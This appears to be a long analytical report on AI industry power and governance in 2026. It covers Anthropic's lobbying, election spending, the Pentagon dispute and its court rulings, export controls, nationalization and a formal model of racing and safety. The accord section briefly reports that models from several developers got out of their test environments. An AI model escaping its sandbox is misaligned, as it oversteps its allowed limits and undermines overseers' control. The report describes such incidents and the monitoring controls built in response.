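Anthropic thinks the difference depends on policy. It wants the government to close two channels through which Chinese developers keep up. One is access to American chips, through smuggling or rental abroad. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia, which is legal because the export law covers selling chips but not using them remotely. The House voted 369 to 22 in January to close this loophole, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

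The other channel is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic says Chinese developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. It wants Congress to make clear that this is illegal and to help American developers share information about it.

Both measures would also protect Anthropic's sales, since Chinese models are among its cheapest competitors. This interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and the gap in compute between the two countries is real. But Anthropic gives no calculation to support the 12 to 24 months, and its own account of how Chinese developers have kept up gives reason to doubt that the government could close both channels fully.

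Anthropic also argues that a close race with China would push developers on both sides to release models without proper precautions. The same reasoning applies to a close race between Anthropic and OpenAI, which export controls do not prevent.

### Paying for elections

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Public First wants stricter oversight. The totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*:

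| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 | 10 |

Other counts are lower. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker's count of $79 million in spending across 68 House and Senate seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used Federal Election Commission records to count $50.7 million in spending by the two networks together in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of it, or 42%, on a single candidate.

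Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, ran in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally. It may have hoped to frighten other legislators away from the subject, as the crypto industry had done in 2024. But two legislators who had written AI laws in other states, Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, won seats in Congress with help from Public First.

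The win counts make Leading the Future look more successful than it was, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest amount spent on such a race was $4.8 million, which groups linked to Leading the Future spent on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Graham's Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. Two thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI will do society more harm than good. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

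The developers could afford to try again. Public First Action, the nonprofit side of Public First, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections, but its donation frees other donors' money for them. Its $40 million is about five hours of revenue at its third-quarter rate of sales. The industry's spending did not make it popular in 2026, and its candidates did best where voters weren't thinking about AI. Leading the Future had planned for this with early advertisements about issues such as the economy and immigration, which often didn't mention AI, according to Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

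### What start-ups can do

A start-up can't outspend a frontier developer on training, so it may do better to specialize in a product that the developer's customers need. Anysphere, for example, has succeeded largely by offering programmers other companies' models inside a better tool, its AI code editor Cursor. In November 2025, it announced that it had raised $2.3 billion at a valuation of $29.3 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI now sell their own coding tools, so Cursor competes with firms whose models it resells.

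The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Within about a week, its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Publishing the weights brings a developer users and a reputation, and makes it harder for a leader to keep prices high. But earning money this way is difficult, because people who run the model on their own machines pay DeepSeek nothing. Anthropic, a competitor and so not a neutral source, says that Chinese developers now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, and that investors have begun to worry about how open-weight models will earn money.

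Other start-ups ally with a larger firm. In September 2025 ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, announced a €1.3 billion investment in the French developer Mistral AI for a stake of about 11%. Unlike Google or Microsoft, ASML doesn't sell a rival model. The investment helps Mistral survive as an independent company, but it would pay for only a small fraction of the compute that OpenAI uses in a year, so it isn't enough for Mistral to catch up with the leading developers.

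Start-ups also benefit from rules that apply only above a certain size. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic also praised the exemptions for smaller companies when it endorsed California's law. Start-ups rarely have lobbyists, but their investors do. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, a16z, has billions of dollars in AI start-ups, including Cursor.

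People disagree about where to set the threshold. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, complained that the leaked bill's lower threshold could apply to much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), a Russian news report. But if the threshold is high, an exemption meant to protect small businesses could also cover a company with one of the most dangerous goals in the industry. Safe Superintelligence, which set out to build superintelligence before selling anything, would be exempt under the framework until its research spending passed $1 billion a year.

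Strict rules can also help the leading developers, because a company with billions in revenue can pay for evaluators more easily than a newcomer can. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the June framework would bring accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its own dominance. The framework's size thresholds weaken that charge, at least where small companies are concerned, but they don't help a challenger just above them.

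### Resignations and public statements

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He said neither company was acting responsibly. Current Anthropic researchers publicly repeated parts of his warning, as Sharma and Monalisa note in The Indian Express.

Coxon had no vote in Congress and no money to influence one, but *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that the warning jolted some lawmakers. Gold's sources described a bill by Senators Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Anthropic's disagreements reportedly held up this bill in October. A resignation can draw attention to a problem for a few weeks, but a company's lobbyists can stay in the negotiations until the end.

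David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued for a general exit in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

Whether resigning from an AI developer helps depends on who stays. An employee who objects to a release can delay it or warn others inside the company, but loses that ability by resigning. However, threatening to resign is more effective if people sometimes do it. The threat will probably become less effective as AI takes over more of the research.

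In November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement declaring Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited its decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark signed, as did some people who want AI to advance faster, and the organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. They had timed the statement shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, but investors bought $81 billion worth and the price rose on the first day. Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it recruit, though, so the statement could still harm it in a way that the share price doesn't reflect.

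### Does being at the frontier buy influence?

The best test so far began on September 12, 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Next, developers and governments in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, the democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

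Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. A White House accord later recommended similar steps for the whole industry. A university or a small start-up would probably not have got the same response. But Anthropic was not solely responsible for it, because Coxon's resignation had put the subject in the news days earlier, and Altman said OpenAI had already been discussing it for weeks.

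Governments were harder to persuade. Alberto Romero writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Anthropic's campaign for a long American lead probably made its offer to cooperate less convincing to Beijing.

Critics of the strategy think it does more harm than its influence justifies. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic induces its rivals to run both races when it races toward superintelligence to lead the race to the top. Amodei concedes that the race to the top also works from second place, though less powerfully, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to be first. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when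 it asked everyone to slow down, and doubts that the industry should police itself at all.

The dispute depends on what would have happened without Anthropic. If OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers would have reached the same point at about the same time, Anthropic has added little speed and some safety. But it seems to have added more than a little speed, because a company that uses more than a million H100-equivalents and has overtaken OpenAI in revenue must put pressure on its competitors, and Amodei himself says it accelerates the field. Still, OpenAI and Google were building ever larger models before Anthropic existed, and nobody can say how much of the acceleration Anthropic caused.

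The evidence supports a modest version of Amodei's claim. A frontier developer can get its competitors to promise to adopt a safety practice, especially one that requires little sacrifice. No developer has yet got its competitors to slow down, and by Amodei's own account AI has advanced "drastically faster" since the summer of 2026.

### Why developers can't simply agree to slow down

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their evidence is that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei on the day he published the essay. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several developers described "intense competitive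 pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, and American antitrust law usually allows it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so the plaintiffs must first prove that there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that it isn't enough to show that competitors behaved alike. Three executives praising an essay doesn't clearly show that they agreed to anything.

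If the companies did make such a promise, good intentions might not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. A court could treat an agreement to train models more slowly the same way, although it might be more lenient toward a shared testing standard that leaves each company free to compete.

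Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to take part in talks between developers or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting. They can both be right, because OpenAI can let in evaluators whenever it wants, but agreeing with other developers to limit the speed of progress is much closer to what the law forbids.

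A safer way for developers to slow down together is to ask for a law. Under a doctrine dating from a 1961 Supreme Court decision, competitors may jointly petition the government, even for rules that would reduce competition. Amodei's November essay proposes such rules, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. If Congress adopted them, the companies would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with each other. But legislation is slow, so Amodei had also urged developers to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A waiver would be quicker, but it would also need the government's help, and Trump has dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "negative forces".

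## What governments can make developers do

The US government can refuse to buy from a frontier developer, block sales of advanced chips to foreign buyers and, in an emergency, put its own orders ahead of everyone else's. But it has not yet made a developer supply a model for a use the developer rejects. The Pentagon tried to make Anthropic do this in early 2026, and their dispute is the best evidence so far of how the state's power compares with a developer's.

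### Buying

A government that buys AI can write conditions into the contract without passing a law. A developer that dislikes the conditions can turn down the contract, and frontier developers no longer need the money much. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in $200 million every 26 hours.

A government can do more damage by threatening a developer's other customers, since many large companies are also government contractors.

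### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because once Anthropic has delivered a model to the military's systems, it can't see how the military uses the model, change the model or shut it down.

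In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, one on lethal autonomous warfare and one on surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address.

The Pentagon didn't want a supplier to have a veto over lawful operations. Emil Michael, who negotiated for it, said Anthropic had expected the military to call in real time if it needed an exception, which would work poorly in a battle. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that the military can't plan properly if the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses. Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he offered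 to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to drop its limits on the military's use of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. These threats were inconsistent, because they implied that Claude was both too dangerous for the military to use and essential to it.

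Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. This was the most dangerous measure for Anthropic, because its main cloud suppliers are also military contractors.

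The Pentagon made the label official on March 3, under two laws. The next morning Michael, who had just described Anthropic as a hostile company in his risk assessment, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two labels in separate courts.

| Date (2026) | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Judge Rita Lin in California grants an injunction | Suspends Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the first label |
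| April 8 | The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, refuses to suspend the second label | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts |
| August 27 | Lin grants summary judgment, a ruling without a trial | Finds the measures in her case unlawful |
| September 25 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the second label by 2 to 1 | The Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

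In April the D.C. Circuit declined for now to halt the US government's labeling of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war. It acknowledged that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, and sped up the case.

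Lin found in August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and that it had given the company no chance to respond first. The law behind the first label covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a backdoor, and argued mostly that it did not trust the company. Lin also found that this law gave Hegseth no power to order contractors to boycott Anthropic.

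The second label rests on a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because the neighboring words in the law describe hostile acts. The majority's reading could also cover a software company that cuts off customers who don't pay.

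The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit blamed the failed contract talks and saw no causal link to Anthropic's public statements. The failed talks could explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from contractors' civilian business. Lin's case covered that wider boycott, and her view that the government was responding to Anthropic's statements explains it better.

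On September 11, before the appeals court ruled, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). After the ruling, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the decision "completely validates the Department's position" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

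On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on November 18 the government asked the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks this one probably will, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

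### What each side could force on the other

The Pentagon could stop using Claude and bar its contractors from using it in their work for the military, but it could not get Anthropic to accept the two uses, and Lin stopped it from destroying the company's other business. Anthropic could defend itself in court, but it could not make the Pentagon keep buying, and it had no way to tell whether the military was respecting the limits in the meantime.

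The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the ban. But Lin attributed the company's good fortune to her injunction, and she had evidence that the full set of measures would have cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone.

The Pentagon's position was stronger because it had other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that many of them had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. OpenAI says its contracts also forbid mass domestic surveillance and using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those limits are real, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for terms it accepted from OpenAI, though Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as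 "safety theater" in a leaked memo.

Anthropic's position was strongest where no other developer could match it. While the government was defending the ban in court, its officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws. By December, vetted security teams in the US public sector could use Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Organizations in an earlier pilot had reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws in four months. A developer with a long lead in every field would be much harder to replace than Anthropic was in February.

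### Voluntary agreements

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, so the accord covers today's frontier models. According to Infosecurity Magazine, companies that train or deploy such models should set up four layers of control:

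1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and afterwards. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts on them.

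The first layer responds to a problem that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed, in which models got out of their test environments. The second and third layers make it harder for a model's developers to be the only judges of its safety.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company can ignore an auditor's warning without breaking the law, and none of the four layers requires it to delay a release. The companies have some reason to keep their word, since they had just seen what Trump could do to a developer that angered him. But a president can lose interest, and the accord creates nothing that would continue without him.

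### Licensing and reporting laws

A law can require a developer to disclose its tests, report accidents or get permission before releasing a model. To enforce it, officials need to know which models exist and have enough expertise to judge them.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report any training run that used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in 2025. An order can take effect within weeks, but the next president can cancel it just as quickly. A law from Congress would last longer, but developers' lobbying and disagreements among legislators have delayed one.

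California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so a fine of this size works mainly by embarrassing the company.

China comes closer to licensing, since a company must pass a security assessment and register its model before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. But these rules don't apply to models that a developer uses only for its own research, which would matter most if AI began to improve itself.

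### Export controls

Export controls require a company to get a license before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. The US Department of Commerce has applied them to advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment since October 2022. They also cover many chips made in Taiwan, because the designs or the factory's tools come from the United States.

For four years the controls didn't stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to close this loophole. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license for chips going to any data center in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing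 performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 this comes to about 15,800, so the limit is:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

This is less than 1% of the capacity that Cottier and Bye estimated for Huawei's Horinger campus, so nobody could train a frontier model below the limit. Linked data centers count as one. The limit also applies to chips that are already abroad. An operator needs permission before it starts renting them to Chinese customers above the limit, and existing operators have 90 days to get a license. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license too, unless they go to American companies.

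A Chinese developer could still rent a few hundred chips in each of many unconnected data centers. This would be a bad way to train one large model, but it could work for serving customers, because each chatbot conversation needs only a few chips. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what social media users see, so officials may struggle to tell whether a company like ByteDance is using rented chips for recommendations or for something else.

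Enforcement may be the bigger weakness. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell asked why the Department of Commerce had done nothing after a classified warning in May about Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that several agencies suspected of smuggling technology to China. The US government has also been willing to relax its controls in exchange for revenue. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers if the government got 25% of the revenue. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) says officials will review applications under the new rule "on a case-by-case basis", which leaves room for similar deals.

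Export controls give the US government more power over Nvidia and foreign developers than over American developers. The Biden administration also planned to control exports of some trained models. The Trump administration never enforced that plan and formally dropped it in the November rule.

### Part ownership

A government can also buy shares in a company. The Chinese state has used small stakes to get a say in large firms. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats. The US government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel in August 2025 but accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

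How much influence a government gains from owning a stake in a developer depends on the rights that come with it. At the price of Anthropic's share sale, 10% of the company would cost about $175 billion, and the founders could still outvote the government with their special shares. Ownership would also give officials a reason to protect the company's profits, which could make them more reluctant to regulate it or to help its competitors.

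### Emergency powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defense and fill them before other orders. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic but never did, so no court has decided whether the law would have allowed it.

The government could probably have used the Defense Production Act to demand a model that Anthropic was already selling. Forcing Anthropic to remove its two limits would have been harder, because the act's regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that the limits were such terms. If the Pentagon had wanted a Claude with different training, it would have needed Anthropic's engineers to build one. A company that willfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, and its managers could go to prison for up to a year.

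A government can stop a model more easily than it can obtain one, because stopping a model doesn't depend on the engineers' goodwill. The Trump administration stopped Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026.

Using emergency powers can also provoke retaliation from abroad. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers around the world began to run short of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

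### Nationalization

Aschenbrenner makes the best-known case for a state project in *Situational Awareness*. He thinks a start-up can't protect its models from Chinese spies, and that private executives shouldn't command a superintelligence. A single national project could also slow down for safety without worrying that a domestic competitor would overtake it. He expected the US government to take charge by 2027 or 2028, probably by working with the companies as it does with defense contractors.

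In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued against merging Western AGI projects into one. Competing developers limit each other's power, and the government and private companies limit each other's too. A merger would remove both checks and might push China to speed up its own efforts. Hadshar and Davidson were unsure whether security would improve, because a single project would be an even more attractive target for spies.

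The Pentagon dispute supports the opponents of government ownership. If the government had owned Claude, nobody outside it could have refused the two uses or sued the Pentagon. Advocates can answer that elected leaders should make such decisions and that the law would still bind them. But people can't easily sue over secret surveillance they don't know about, and Anthropic could sue because it had its own rights to defend and its own money to do so.

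Nationalization would also be difficult to carry out. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Anthropic alone was worth $1.75 trillion when it sold shares to the public, about a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year. Since Anthropic rents most of its compute, the government would also need to control the data centers, and the government could not stop the staff from quitting.

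A war or a major AI disaster could quickly make a government takeover of an AI developer more politically feasible. The US government took over the railroads in December 1917, eight months after the country entered the First World War, and returned them in 1920. Without such an emergency, the government is more likely to increase its control through contracts, testing and export rules than to buy or seize a developer.

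### How control moved in earlier technologies

Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, compares AI with three other technologies that had both great commercial value and military importance. Each went through similar phases in the United States:

| Technology | Emergence | Commercialization | Consolidation and conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | 1957–1991 | 1992–2000 | From 2001 |
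| Biotechnology | 1953–1979 | 1980–2000 | From 2001 |
| Cryptography | 1970–1980 | 1981–1990 | From 1991 |
| AI | 1956–2012 | From 2013 | |

At first the state and companies both invest in the technology and support research. As the technology matures, the state tries to stop companies and researchers from spreading knowledge, talent and products to its rivals.

Governments don't always manage to control a technology. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls but let officials obtain the keys. Researchers and companies opposed it, and few people bought it. The government loosened its export rules for encryption in 2000, when anyone could already download strong encryption. Satellites were easier to control because few companies could build them. Congress tightened the export rules for satellites in 1998, but European manufacturers responded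 by selling ones without American parts.

A trained model is a file that people can copy, like encryption software, while advanced chips, like satellites, come from a few factories. This helps explain why the US government controls chips much more tightly than models. The satellite case also suggests a drawback, since every restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei.

Leung predicted that the state would use export controls and put more pressure on AI companies to serve national defense, and that some companies would sell to it with little friction. These predictions have held up well. Leung also expected researchers to lose political influence, but it is less clear that they have, since Coxon's resignation from Anthropic jolted Congress in 2026. Leung's three historical cases are all American, so they offer little evidence about countries that never had a leading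 company to control.

### States without a frontier developer

Most governments can't train a frontier model or order anyone to build one for them. How much they can achieve depends on what they can offer or withhold, though pessimists think they can choose only which foreign company or great power to depend on. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) objects that research on US-China rivalry often overlooks such countries, and calls some of them "technological swing states".

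The European Union can set conditions for selling in its large market. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Officials can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or order it to withdraw a model. For Anthropic, the maximum fine would be about $1 billion, or ten days of its spending on compute. That is enough to make a company comply if complying costs less than leaving the market. But a developer can withhold its product, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024 because of regulatory uncertainty. The EU also can't use market access to stop an American developer from using a model internally.

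The Netherlands can refuse export licenses for ASML's most advanced chip-printing machines, and has kept them out of China since 2019. But it did so under American pressure, and ASML depends on a factory in San Diego for the machines' light sources, so the Dutch government would find it much harder to use the same power against the United States.

Once a company has built a data center in another country, that country's government can tax it, inspect it or cut off its electricity. Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Economists have long observed that a host country gains bargaining power once a foreign company has sunk its money into a mine. Data centers give the host less bargaining power than mines do, because the chips go out of date within a few years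 and the United States can refuse to license new ones. The November rule also favors American-owned data centers in Malaysia over Malaysian-owned ones.

A country can limit its dependence on a developer by controlling the parts of a system it can run itself. On November 27, 2026, Poland signed a five-year deal, worth about $300 million, for Maven, the American company Palantir's military AI system. Poland's defense minister said the Polish armed forces would keep all the servers and data. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* points out that Poland will still depend on Palantir to write and update the software. An open-weight model would make Poland more independent, but wouldn't guarantee it access to the next model.

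A country like Poland has little power over the leading developers, but countries that supply something the developers can't replace have more. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together make the machines that print advanced chips, most of the chips themselves, most of the fast memory and many of the specialized chemicals. Acting together, they could stop the production of frontier chips for everyone, including the United States. They have never threatened to do so, and all four rely on American military protection. They would probably consider it only if they feared the leading AI power more than they feared losing its protection.

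## How unequal strength affects safety in a race to be first

A developer that is far ahead can stop to test its system before a rival catches up, but if two developers are level, the one that stops will probably lose the race. In the best-known mathematical model of this idea, a race between two teams is safest when one is far ahead of the other.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

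A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. This lead is on the same scale as safety, not in months: a lead of 0.2 means that the follower must give up 0.2 more safety than the leader to draw level. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower has two options:

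- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI is safe with probability *s*, so this is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower.
- It can overtake the leader by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Its own AI then works with that probability, so this is worth almost *s* − Δ.

The follower is indifferent when the two are equal:

*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = Δ/*e*

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. If it were any more careful than Δ/*e*, the follower would overtake it. It has no reason to be less careful, because it is already winning.

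| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |

In the second row, the follower could win only with a safety level just under 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the follower, so it doesn't try to win.

Increasing the lead or reducing the enmity therefore improves safety, and halving the enmity helps exactly as much as doubling the lead. But a larger lead also leaves the winner with more power over everyone else, and that drawback can enter the model only through the follower's enmity.

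### More teams and more information

With more than two teams, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than willingness to take risks. For a maximum of 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
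| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous because they narrow the gap between the best two. With *n* teams, the average gap is µ/(*n* + 1), so when µ is 2 it falls from 0.67 for two teams to 0.33 for five. But if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and the winner of a large field is rarely weak.

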